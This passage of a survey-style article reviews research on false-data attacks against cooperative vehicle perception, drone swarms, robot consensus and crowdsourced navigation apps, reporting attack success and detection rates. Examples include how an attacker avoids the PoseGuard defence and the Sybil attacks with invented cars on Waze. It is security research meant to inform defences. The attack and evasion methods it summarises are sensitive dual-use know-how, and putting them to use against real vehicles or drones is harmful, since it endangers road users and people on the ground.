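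The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, checks only objects that could affect the victim's driving. If the shared data about such an object conflict with the victim's own sensor data, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' feature maps in the small area around the object, so the altered cells make up a large part of the comparison. PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of scenario attacks on OPV2V and 49% to 53% on V2X-Real. It also flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

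These rates depend on how the attacker behaves. To outweigh the honest vehicles' data, PosePert amplifies its false features, by a factor of two to three on OPV2V and 1.2 on V2X-Real. PoseGuard mainly detects this amplification. The researchers also tested a simpler version of the attack at normal strength, again on single frames:

| Dataset and perception model | Success, normal strength | Detected by PoseGuard | Success, full attack | Detected by PoseGuard |
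|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V, AttFusion | 41.7% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| OPV2V, V2VNet | 67.7% | 15.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| OPV2V, CoBEVT | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| V2X-Real, AttFusion | 58.0% | 9.0% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

On V2X-Real, an attacker who gave up amplification would succeed in 58% of cases instead of 76%, but the detection rate would fall from 80.5% to 9%. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard would probably make that choice. The high detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not try to avoid this defence.

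### When honest vehicles look dishonest

Some defences try to identify both the false object and the vehicle responsible for the false data. MATE, for example, raises a vehicle's trust score when its reports match those of other vehicles and lowers the score when the vehicle fails to report an object it should be able to see. Vehicles with low scores then have less influence on the shared picture.

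Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such defences against honest vehicles in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. Their attack, TrustFlip, uses a physical object that lidar registers differently from different angles. The attacker places it on the road and does not need to hack a car or send a false message.

One version has two parallel panels with a gap between them. It resembles a car from the side, but most laser beams from directly behind pass through the gap, so a following car detects nothing. Cars to the side report a vehicle and the following car reports an empty road, each accurately reporting what its sensors detect. The defence treats the following car as at fault and reduces its influence or excludes it.

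The researchers tested several such objects on OPV2V. The table gives the results for the most effective object against each defence, and each row uses a single perception model. The last column adds TrustReflect, the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Defence | Honest car penalised, ordinary car on the road | Honest car penalised, TrustFlip object | TrustFlip object with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
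| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | 31.7% | 39.1% | 8.3% |
| CAD | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |

CAD does not itself assign a trust score, so its figures count alarms at the object's position. The attack was weaker on V2X-Real, partly because MATE penalised the honest car in 27.8% of cases even without the attack. The TrustFlip object raised this share to 55.2%.

Excluding an honest car also makes the shared picture less accurate. Average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections, fell by up to 6 points. The drop depends on whether the excluded car could see areas that the others could not.

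These results show a trade-off for trust scores. A defence must react strongly to a disagreement over one object to catch an attacker who falsifies only that object. But honest vehicles can also disagree over one object, and a strong reaction then penalises whichever vehicle is in the minority. ROBOSAC compares all the detected objects at once, so a single object rarely changed its overall result. This helped it resist TrustFlip, but also meant that it caught no more than 5% of PosePert's shifts.

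*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that consistency checks between vehicles should be a core requirement. TrustFlip shows that disagreement alone is poor evidence of dishonesty, though this does not refute the survey's argument. A system can treat the disputed spot as uncertain without deciding which vehicle to blame.

TrustReflect takes this approach. Each car applies the defence to its own data and marks any suspicious area as uncertain. Other vehicles then leave that area out when they calculate trust. A dishonest car could mark its own false data as uncertain to protect its score, but the others would then ignore that data too. A dishonest car could still withhold useful information without penalty by marking it as uncertain.

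The physical evidence for TrustFlip is limited. Liu and colleagues built full-size versions of two objects and scanned them with a lidar on a closed road. As intended, the detector missed the objects when they were scanned from behind and detected a vehicle when they were scanned from the side. The objects and vehicles were stationary, and the scans did not test whether a group of moving cars would lose trust in one of its members.

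### One false report among many true ones

A dishonest car can also get too high a trust score if most of its reports are true. Suppose that in each of ten frames, the car reports 20 objects correctly and invents one. A score that pools all its reports contains 200 agreements and ten contradictions, so the car appears to be 95% reliable. Collecting more frames does not lower the score if the ratio of true to false reports stays the same.

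*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SABER, which keeps a separate score for each vehicle's reports about each suspicious object. A vehicle's overall trust cannot exceed its lowest score. In the example, the invented object would have ten contradictions and no agreements, so the car's trust would fall sharply.

On OPV2V with late fusion, SABER identified every attacker who added a single object, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. MATE identified 11.4% of these attackers, with a false positive rate of 10.1%. When attackers removed objects, SABER identified 90.3% of them and MATE 97.2%, but MATE wrongly flagged about four times as many honest vehicles.

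The tests did not include shifted objects. SABER would probably miss many of them because it treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap by at least 30%, and a car moved half a metre sideways still overlaps its true position by 57%. SABER may also be vulnerable to TrustFlip, which creates the kind of lasting disagreement over one object that SABER checks for. An attack that lasts only one or two frames may end before SABER reacts.

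Most of these defences also depend on honest vehicles outnumbering dishonest ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, found that several attackers can make one another appear trustworthy by sending data that agrees. Their defence also checks small areas of the feature maps and how well each map fits the layout detected by the car's own sensors. With four attackers on OPV2V, it kept average precision at 69 out of 100, while defences that relied on one kind of agreement deteriorated severely.

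### Assumptions about the attacker and the car

Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume that the attacker can inspect the perception model. This assumption is reasonable if every vehicle uses the same model, since the attacker's own car then contains a copy. It would be a serious limitation if carmakers could block the attack by keeping their models secret or using different ones.

Later evidence suggests this would offer little protection. PosePert succeeded in 87.5% of single-frame cases when the attacker and the victim used different models joined by a common feature format. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied fleets with mixed sensors, using an attack prepared in advance on a substitute model. The attack cut average precision from 90 to 6 out of 100 on one OPV2V system. In that test the substitute had the same general design as the victim's model,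 but the attack also worked across designs and on V2X-Real recordings.

In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker no access to the victim's model or its output. The attacker trained on other models and altered only areas that the victim could not see well. The false data passed two agreement-based defences, including ROBOSAC, almost every time. A new defence that also checks whether objects move consistently from frame to frame caught more than 90% of these attacks. The attacker still needs to know the format in which vehicles exchange features, but vehicles cannot cooperate without a common format.

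The results on braking and collisions also assume modular driving software, in which separate programs detect objects, track them, predict their paths and plan the car's response. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test systems in which one neural network does all of this. Such a network might ignore a small shift or react to it more strongly.

The effect of false data also depends on how a car uses shared data. In *CoSel* (2026), the car plans several possible paths from its own sensors and uses shared detections only to help choose among them. False data could still lead it to choose a bad path, but could not create a new one. In closed-loop simulation, the driving score was 70.7 with detections from a roadside unit and 62.9 with the car's own detections alone.

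*CoSel* also indicates what a car loses if it discards shared data as a precaution. The researchers removed pedestrians from the car's own sensor data in 72 scenarios. The car collided in 19 of them with shared data and in 50 with the planner on its own.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies reports a moving car braking or crashing on a real road because of a false shared object. The Mcity experiments altered recordings, the TrustFlip objects were stationary, and PosePert's braking and collisions happened in the CARLA simulator with open-source research software. Commercial systems may have undisclosed defences, or weaknesses that the research software lacks.

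## Experiments on drone swarms and monitoring teams

A car that receives false perception data can usually check the data against its own sensors. Drones in a swarm often lack such sensors and steer by the positions that the other drones report. Teams that monitor an area also merge their readings, so false data can distort the team's measurements as well as its flight path.

### How a swarm steers

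In a swarm without a central controller, each drone continually repeats four steps:

1. It computes its own position and velocity from GPS and other sensors.
2. It exchanges these values with the other drones.
3. It compares them to find the distance to each neighbour and how fast that distance is changing.
4. It calculates a new steering command.

The command has to balance three goals: moving towards the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping formation. The software calculates a velocity for each goal and adds them together, using weights that its designers have tuned.

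Suppose a drone is passing an obstacle. Collision avoidance pushes it away from the obstacle at 2 metres per second, and the formation goal pulls it back at 1 metre per second, so it moves away at 1 metre per second. If a neighbour then appears further away, the formation pull might rise to 3 metres per second. The drone would then move towards the obstacle, even though its own position is correct and its collision avoidance still works.

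### One false position, another drone's crash

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested whether a position error of 5 or 10 metres in one drone could make a different drone crash. Most GPS defences ignore errors this small, because ordinary GPS errors can be just as large.

In the main example, five simulated drones are making a delivery. An obstacle blocks drone 5, which begins to fly round it. The attacker spoofs drone 4's GPS signal, so drone 4 broadcasts a position too far to the right. The distance between the two drones appears to have grown, so drone 5's software adds a velocity towards drone 4 to restore the formation. That velocity outweighs the one for avoiding the obstacle, and drone 5 hits it.

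The outcome depends on how long the spoofing lasts. If it stops too soon, drone 5 passes the obstacle on its original side. If it lasts too long, drone 5 crosses over and passes on the other side.

Drone 5 crashes, but drone 4 does not. Because drone 5 never receives a counterfeit signal, its own GPS record would not reveal the attack. The GPS jamming that brought down 46 drones at a show in Hong Kong was far more obvious.

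### Success rates by swarm size

Yao and colleagues tested two published control algorithms in a simulator. The Vicsek algorithm prioritises formation over collision avoidance, and its swarms flew to a destination 233.5 metres away, past one obstacle. The Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritises avoiding collisions, and its swarms explored a square 300 metres wide with 14 obstacles. The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination of algorithm, swarm size and position error. Without an attack, no drone collided.

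A search program then simulated each mission many times, varying the spoofing. The search succeeded if, in at least one simulation, a drone other than the spoofed one crashed or stopped making progress.

| Algorithm and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

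These percentages are the share of missions that a well-informed attacker could disrupt, not the chance that any one attack works. The attacker knows the control algorithm, the flight path and the obstacle's position, and can rehearse in a simulator. With five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre error, a random search succeeded in 8% of missions, while an earlier version of the guided search succeeded in 49%.

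That earlier version found no harmful case against the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but the later one disrupted the algorithm in most missions. A safety test may therefore find no weakness because its search was poor.

Larger swarms did worse mainly because they were denser. Every swarm started at random positions within the same 50-metre range, so 15 drones had less room than five, and a small change of course was more likely to end in a collision. Yao and colleagues chose this range because drones that started further apart were unlikely to collide even under attack. Larger swarms also gave the attacker more chances to succeed, because success required only one harmful combination of a spoofed drone and a victim. Five drones have 20 possible combinations, while 15 have 210.

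The Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14, so the table does not show that the Vicsek algorithm is safer. Vicsek drones hit the obstacle, while Olfati-Saber drones hit each other.

Some of those collisions began when a drone got trapped. The Olfati-Saber algorithm treats obstacles and other drones as sources of attraction and repulsion, and a drone can get stuck where these forces cancel out. In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle, and the drones around it blocked its way out. It stopped, and another drone flew into it. Stopping is therefore not always safe in a dense swarm.

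Both algorithms use only GPS positions to avoid collisions, so a drone with a working camera or rangefinder might have avoided some of these crashes. The simulations also left out wind and other disturbances. Ordinary GPS errors can be as large as those introduced by the attacks, so tests with realistic noise would help show how often such a swarm might crash without an attacker. Researchers have spoofed single real drones, but Yao and colleagues had no GPS transmitter and altered the readings in software.

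### Comparing positions with measured distances

Many protocols for groups with Byzantine agents ensure that all members receive the same data, because a dishonest member might send different values to different neighbours. Yao and colleagues point out that this does not help against their attack, because drone 4 already sends every drone the same wrong position.

In their overview of swarm security, Wang and colleagues propose that drones detect false GPS positions by independently measuring their distances from one another and comparing these with the distances implied by GPS. If the mismatch is large, the swarm estimates the suspect drone's position from neighbours judged more reliable.

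However, the mismatch depends on the direction of the error. Suppose two drones are 10 metres apart and one misreports its position by 5 metres. If the error points directly away from the other drone, the reported distance is 15 metres and the mismatch is 5 metres. If it points sideways, the reported distance is √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 metres and the mismatch is only 1.2 metres. The check therefore works best with neighbours in several directions. Wang and colleagues add that some drones may save energy by not helping, which would leave fewer measurements.

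### False positions in collision avoidance

In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) studied robots that travel to separate destinations rather than flying in formation, and use one another's positions only to avoid collisions. The attacker falsifies one robot's reports to affect another robot. Drones in US airspace have had to broadcast their identity and position since March 2024. Unlike signed V2X messages, these broadcasts are not authenticated.

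The researchers attacked two algorithms. ORCA recalculates each robot's velocity at every step to avoid predicted collisions, while GLAS uses a learned policy. Their program searched for five kinds of harm, with ten runs for each kind and five false messages per run. It then looked for the smallest number of messages that would cause the harm.

| Intended harm | ORCA: successful runs | ORCA: fewest messages | GLAS: successful runs | GLAS: fewest messages |
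|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with another robot | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Collision with an obstacle | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Steering a robot into a chosen area | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 |
| Stopping a robot | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Delaying a robot | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 |

The harms vary in severity. A robot counted as stopped if it moved less than 10 centimetres in five seconds, and as delayed if it took more than twice its normal time.

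ORCA is vulnerable to a single false message because the algorithm can change a robot's velocity abruptly from one step to the next, whereas GLAS changes velocity more smoothly. ORCA also guarantees safety only while a collision-free velocity exists. A false position can make every available velocity appear to lead to a collision. ORCA then picks the velocity it calculates to be least dangerous, which may lead to a real collision or leave the robot waiting indefinitely.

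The attacks depend on careful planning, including timing. When Yeke and colleagues sent false data at random times and with random errors, five messages caused a collision in 10% of runs and ten messages in 20%. Random data never stopped, delayed or diverted a robot as intended. The researchers also shifted one planned attack by up to two seconds in five trials, and it failed in two of them because the robots had already passed the obstacle.

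Standard detectors raised no alarm because the false positions stayed within normal GPS noise. The researchers then made two detectors more sensitive. One checked each measurement separately, and it caught 47% of the false values and wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine ones. The other added up small errors over time, and it caught 89% and wrongly flagged 19%. According to Yeke and colleagues, reliable drone detectors typically have a false positive rate below 1%.

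They also tested three small Crazyflie drones in a room 6 metres square, where a camera system supplied the positions. The drones normally passed to the right of an obstacle, but under attack one took a longer route. This shows that the effect can occur in real flight, although the attack caused a detour rather than a collision and the test did not involve GPS signals.

Large groups are harder to attack with precision. In one set of tests, an attack needed about five false messages when the falsified robot was next to the victim and about ten when other robots were between them. The results of Yao and colleagues are compatible with this because they counted a crash of any drone except the spoofed one. A dense group gives an attacker more ways to cause a collision but makes it harder to steer a chosen robot to a chosen place.

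Perhaps few current drones are exposed to this attack. Yeke and colleagues found that three widely used open-source autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, do not yet use other robots' positions to avoid collisions. If they start to, few drones could check the reported positions by camera, since only 0.8% of 32,190 PX4 flight logs showed a vision sensor in use.

### Averaging readings when one member lies

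A drone's reported position has a single source, but members of a monitoring team may all measure the same quantity, such as air temperature, so they can compare their values.

Suppose a drone reads 20 degrees and its four neighbours report 19, 21, 22 and a false 90. The plain average of all five values is 34.4, far above the four genuine readings. If the drone discards the lowest and highest neighbour reports, 19 and 90, the average of the remaining values is 21.

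The danger increases when a team repeats the averaging so that all its members reach a common value. A single agent that never changes its own value can then pull all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a trimming rule called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) that limits this influence. Let F be the largest number of dishonest neighbours that an agent has to tolerate. At each step, every honest agent does the following:

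1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it removes the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It treats the values lower than its own in the same way.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones that remain. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

An agent always keeps its own reading. If the drone had read 19 and its neighbours had reported 20, 21, 22 and 90, no value would be lower than its own, so it would remove only the 90. The average would be 20.5.

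If each honest agent has at most F dishonest neighbours, this trimming rule keeps honest agents' values within the range of their original readings. A false value above every honest one could survive the trimming only if the agent had removed F other values at least as high. Those would also be false, so the agent would have more than F dishonest neighbours, which contradicts the assumption.

### The network condition

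Keeping agents' values within a safe range does not guarantee that they agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent has links to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. If one group reads 20, the other reads 30, and F is 2, every agent discards both values from the other group as extreme. The groups then never agree, even though no agent sends false data.

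The network therefore needs enough direct links between groups. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Their theorems cover liars that send the same value to all their neighbours, in a network whose links do not change:

- If there are at most F liars in the whole network, honest agents are certain to agree if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group.
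- If there are at most F liars among each honest agent's neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough to guarantee agreement. A network that is not even (F + 1)-robust cannot guarantee it.

Five drones that are all in direct contact meet both conditions for tolerating one drone that sends false data. The second guarantee requires more links as F grows, because every agent needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours. To tolerate three neighbours that send false data, a drone would need links to at least seven others.

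Drones gain and lose links as they move, but the guarantees still hold if the network regularly returns to a sufficiently robust state. In a simulation with 14 agents and one liar, the network was guaranteed to be robust enough in only one step out of ten, and the honest agents still agreed, though more slowly. Checking robustness is difficult. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for an arbitrary network, because the check has to consider every possible pair of groups.

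*Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to reduce the number of links agents need. Each agent sends its neighbours the values it received as well as its own, so they can recalculate its result and exclude it if it broke the rule. Honest agents then choose new neighbours from those that remain, and may need only one each. Recalculating can expose a false calculation but not a false initial measurement, and Gao and colleagues assume that no attack occurs at the start. They support the method with a proof and a numerical example, but do not test it on robots.

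### Lies within the honest range

W-MSR can't remove the influence of a drone that reports a false but ordinary-looking value. Suppose the five drones from the temperature example are all in contact and repeat the calculation with equal weights and F = 1. The honest readings are 19, 20, 21 and 22, which average 20.5. The fifth drone reports the same false value every time.

| False value | Final result, plain averaging | Final result, W-MSR |
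|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 21.0 |
| 22 | 22 | 21.1 |
| 19 | 19 | 19.9 |

With W-MSR, a modest false reading of 22 raises the result slightly more than an extreme one of 90. The bias is small here because the honest readings are close together and every drone is in contact with every other. In the 14-agent simulation, the agent sending false values had more links than any other, and the honest values lay between 0 and 1. LeBlanc and colleagues note that this agent could have steered the result to any value in that range by holding that value from the start.

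Trimming can also discard a correct reading. If the neighbour that reports 90 is the only drone above a new fire, the rule removes the only reading that would reveal the fire. LeBlanc and colleagues consider the rule reasonable when any value within the range of the honest drones' readings is acceptable, which may be true of an average temperature but not of a local hot spot. A fire-monitoring team could still use a trimmed average for the background temperature, but it would need another way to check extreme reports, such as sending a second drone.

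### Liars in a swarm of real robots

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes tests of a different filter on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots moved at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25%. The dishonest robots always reported 0%.

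The robots kept their estimates in a blockchain, a shared record that a majority of them had to approve. Submitting an estimate cost a robot 40 tokens. Once the record held as many new estimates as there were robots, the software discarded those more than 20 percentage points from the current group estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates were kept got their tokens back with a bonus, while the others lost theirs. Every robot also received a small income at longer and longer intervals, so a robot whose estimates were repeatedly discarded could soon afford to submit very few.

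With nine of the 24 robots sending false values, a plain average would be about 15.6%, an error of 9.4 percentage points. With the filter, the median error stayed below 2.2 points. It was 0.6 points when no robot sent false values, so the filter did not noticeably reduce accuracy in that case. The swarm took longer to converge as the number of robots sending false values increased. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, and the results were similar. In simulation, the filter also worked against robots that sent random values.

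The 20-point limit lets moderate lies through. Once the group estimate is 25%, any report between 5% and 45% passes. Under the published rule, even a report of 0% passes while the group estimate is below 20%, and with nine liars the estimate should start below that level. The filter presumably starts to reject the liars only after random differences between rounds lift the estimate above 20%. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter dishonest robots could get around their rules.

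Honest robots can also be penalised. In one simulated run with 18 honest robots, two submitted inaccurate estimates early on, when they had examined only a few tiles. They therefore earned far fewer tokens than the rest, which reduced their influence on the result.

The floor never changed during the experiments. In a spreading fire, the first correct report of a sudden change might differ from the group estimate by more than the limit, and the honest drone that sent it would then lose its tokens. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a changing environment would require different rules, such as removing old estimates. The robots also added data to the record in batches at least 15 seconds apart. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels at least 75 metres in that time, so this method could support a slow survey but not collision avoidance.

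The filter depends on a fixed list of robots with an honest majority, so it would be open to a Sybil attack if newcomers could join freely.

### False tracks that support one another

A liar can also submit a large amount of self-consistent false data. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (Holden, Dayoub and colleagues, 2026) studies how investigators could reconstruct the routes of several lunar rovers from the data their operators provide. In one example, rover C enters a forbidden zone and reports a false route. Four measurements support C's account, and only two true sightings by rovers A and B contradict it. A method that tries to discard as few measurements as possible will reject the two true ones.

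Holden and colleagues instead judge each rover as a whole. Their method considers every possible group of trustworthy rovers and selects the one whose members' measurements agree best with one another and worst with those of the other rovers. It then reconstructs the routes using only the selected group's measurements. In simulations with five rovers, and on recorded routes from terrain resembling a planet's surface, the method identified dishonest rovers and reconstructed the routes more accurately than two standard methods that discard single measurements.

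The method assumes that at least one rover is unreliable and that no more than half are. It is not designed to show that all the rovers in a team are reliable, so investigators would need another reason to suspect a team before using it. It also works only after the event, so it could help explain a missed target but not prevent one.

### Gaps in coverage

A monitoring team also has to decide which drone watches which area. *On Enhancing Structural Resilience of Multirobot Coverage Control with Bearing Rigidity* (2025) gives wildfire monitoring as an example. In the classic solution, each robot covers the points that are closer to it than to any other robot, and moves to the centre of that area.

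A false position can therefore leave a gap. Suppose two drones watch a strip 1,000 metres long, and each can observe 250 metres in either direction. They cover the whole strip when they are at 250 and 750 metres. If the second drone stays at 750 metres but reports 650, the first drone calculates a smaller area for itself and settles at about 217 metres, from where it can observe only as far as 467. Neither drone then watches the 33 metres between 467 and 500. Based on the reported positions, the gap would be between 900 and 1,000 metres, which the second drone is already watching, so an operator who relied on those positions would send a third drone to the wrong place.

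A team can cope more easily with a robot that breaks down than with one that sends false data. *Distributed Area Coverage Control with Imprecise Robot Localization* (2024) simulated a team in which one robot stopped moving but its sensor still worked. The others moved around it, and the team still covered 98.4% of the maximum possible area. In *Frontier-led Swarming* (2021), two robots in a team of eight switched off and on at random every 30 seconds. The others treated a robot as lost if it failed to reply for three seconds, and the team finished its task in 372 seconds on average. A robot that replies promptly with false data would not trigger this check.

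*Failure-Resilient Coverage Maximization with Multiple Robots* (2020) plans routes to allow for a limited number of robots that may fail or come under attack. The spare coverage could also reduce the harm from a robot that sends false data, but the method assumes that every robot knows its exact position and can always communicate. None of these coverage studies tested falsified fire reports, so they don't show how often an attack would cause missed fires or false alarms.

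A team can lose coverage even when no robot fails or sends false data. *Loss of Distributed Coverage Using Lazy Agents* (2023) proves this for robots programmed to minimise the areas they are responsible for. In an area of a particular shape, a certain order of messages causes an immediate loss of coverage if the number of robots exceeds a threshold. With fewer robots, the same order preserves coverage and divides the area equally. The paper recommends testing with the same number of robots as the real deployment. The swarm experiments support this advice, because the same position error disrupted far more missions in larger swarms.

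## Tests on real navigation apps, cars and drones

Most of the swarm experiments ran in simulators, where a crash does no damage and the researchers know every rule. Outsiders have to discover a commercial product's rules by trial and error, so tests on working products give better evidence of what an attacker could do. But the products' users have not agreed to take part in an experiment, so researchers have to limit the tests to keep the tests safe.

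### Fifteen invented drivers on Waze

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) describes the first Sybil attack on Waze, Google's navigation app. The researchers carried it out at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, using software that imitated a group of phones, each running the genuine Waze app with a false GPS position. Because the app was genuine, a more secure connection between app and server would not have stopped the attack.

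Fifteen fake drivers were enough to make Waze show a traffic jam, but earlier attempts failed. Groups of stationary cars had no effect, perhaps because Waze classified them as people who had opened the app but not yet set off. Slow-moving cars also failed at first. The campus is a low-speed area, and Waze seemed to report a jam only when traffic was much slower than it had previously been on the same road. The fake drivers therefore first had to create a record of faster traffic.

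The jam then appeared on the map with an average speed of 8 km/h and stayed for about 20 minutes after the fake cars stopped driving. It also changed the route Waze recommended, from one of 1.5 km that took three minutes to one of 1.6 km that took four.

The researchers varied the timing and movements of the invented drivers to make them look human. When they removed these variations one by one, the jam still appeared. Waze also accepted many reports from a small number of internet addresses, which a simple check could have flagged.

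The team avoided major roads and stayed on campus to limit the effect on the public. They also decided not to report false road closures because the risk to real users was too great. But they had chosen the campus partly because its many Waze users made the results more credible, and some of those users could have seen the false jam. In the slides for a 2015 talk, Ben Sinai and colleagues quote a critic who compared the test to physically blocking a major road.

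### From one invented car to a thousand

A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, instead looked for roads with no Waze users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, ran their tests on rural roads in the early hours and repeatedly scanned the surrounding area for real users. A university ethics board approved the study. According to Jezebel's *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you*, the team worked from 2 to 5 a.m. every night for two weeks near Baird, Texas, and stopped twice when real drivers came within ten miles. The scans could not detect users who had made themselves invisible in the app, so some risk remained.

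On an empty road, a single slow car always produced a jam. The result was the same on 18 further roads in five US states and British Columbia. To find out what happens when reports conflict, the researchers sent a slow group and a fast group of invented cars along a road together. The speed that Waze displayed closely matched this formula:

S = (S_m × n_m + S_a × n_s) / (n_m + n_s)

Here n_m is the number of cars in the larger group, S_m is their speed, n_s is the number of cars in the smaller group, and S_a is the plain average speed of all the cars. The formula gives a result closer to the majority's speed than the plain average is. If three cars report 10 mph and two report 65 mph, the plain average is 32 mph but the formula gives 18.8 mph. If two report 10 mph and three report 65 mph, the plain average is 43 mph but the formula gives 56.2 mph. Waze showed a jam on a highway when the calculated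 speed was below 40 mph, so only the first case would appear as a jam.

This rule protects honest drivers only while they outnumber the invented ones. In a 50-minute test, three slow cars drove past every ten minutes and two fast ones imitated honest drivers. The jam stayed on the map throughout. A jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if no more cars of any kind came, but disappeared within two to five minutes once reported speeds returned to normal.

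For the largest test, the researchers replaced the imitated phones with much simpler programs and ran 1,000 invented cars from one server. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the hour. The server used only 2% of its processing capacity, so computing power would hardly limit an attacker.

Waze automatically rerouted one of the researchers' own accounts around a false jam, but only if the detour was quicker than the estimated time through the jam. A false jam on a road with no quicker alternative may therefore not divert anyone.

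False reports of accidents and roadworks spread to Google Maps within about two minutes, without any check, but the false jams did not. A driver comparing the two apps would have seen the same false report in both, only because both got it from the same source.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The artist Simon Weckert put 99 real phones in a handcart and pulled it through Berlin, and Google Maps turned nearly empty streets from green to red. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that he borrowed or rented the phones for a single day after more than a year of planning. Each had its own SIM card and Google account. The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones* places the walk in the summer of 2019, though some accounts date it to February 2020, when Weckert published the work.

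As in the Waze tests, the phones had to move. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, citing an interview with Weckert in a German newspaper, reports that Google Maps ignored the cart whenever it stopped. He often had to pull it up and down the same street before a jam appeared. When a car using Google Maps drove past, the street returned to normal on the map.

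That last detail suggests that Google Maps did not weigh reports as Waze had in the Santa Barbara tests. Under the Waze formula, 99 slow phones would easily have outweighed one fast car. Google may have given more weight to the newest report, or recognised that a car could not have passed through a real jam. The only evidence is one man's recollection, with no measurements to show which explanation is right.

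Weckert worked without the safeguards of a university study. He walked through public streets in the daytime, with no trial run. The only precaution Android Authority describes was keeping the date secret to protect the lenders' Google accounts.

Others soon repeated the experiment, in one case with as few as 20 phones. The Swiss retailer Digitec had less success in Zurich. Its 43 phones had no effect on the first street, though a larger number later produced a jam nearby. The number of phones needed evidently depends on the street. Digitec also estimates that one bridge in Weckert's video is about 70 metres long, which would leave 70 centimetres for each phone if all 99 were spread along it. Cars cannot stand that close together, so a limit on vehicles per metre might have exposed the cart, but it might also have flagged a bus full of passengers.

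In 2022, Eryonucu and Papadimitratos showed in *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* that an attacker could also mislead Google Maps with invented devices, even from another city.

### Did any driver change course?

| Test | Map | Route offered | Real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Sinai and colleagues, Waze | False jam | Changed | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, Waze | False jam | Changed for the researchers' own account | Kept away from the test |
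| Weckert, Google Maps | False jam | Change claimed | Diversion claimed, not measured |

News reports claimed more than this evidence shows. Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze* states that the jam lasted for hours and made drivers leave their routes, and Gravé-Lazi repeats the claim in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams*. The research paper documents a change in the recommended route and says that the attack could "potentially" divert users, but it doesn't record any driver taking the detour. Weckert likewise told Vice, in *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps using a red wagon*, that his virtual traffic would send cars another way, but he did not count any cars that changed route.

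Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, found no earlier research that measured the effect on honest users. This gap exists partly because, as they note, running such an attack on real users would be unethical. They used a traffic simulation of Ingolstadt instead. Fake users equal to 3% of the app's real users raised average travel time by up to 20%, but the attack had less effect on roads with many honest users.

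The Waze tests could not properly examine this protective effect. Wang and colleagues chose empty roads for safety, so the honest drivers in their tests were simulated too. On a busy road, real drivers would speed up, slow down and leave at junctions, so an attacker would have to outnumber a group whose size keeps changing. The finding that one car can create a jam therefore applies to deserted roads, such as those in the early hours of the morning.

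All three demonstrations made apps show false jams. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, describe the reverse attack, which makes a congested road appear clear so that the app sends more drivers into the queue. This should be harder, because data from the invented cars has to outweigh data from the phones of everyone stuck in the jam. A test would need a real jam with people in it, which may be why researchers have described the attack only in theory.

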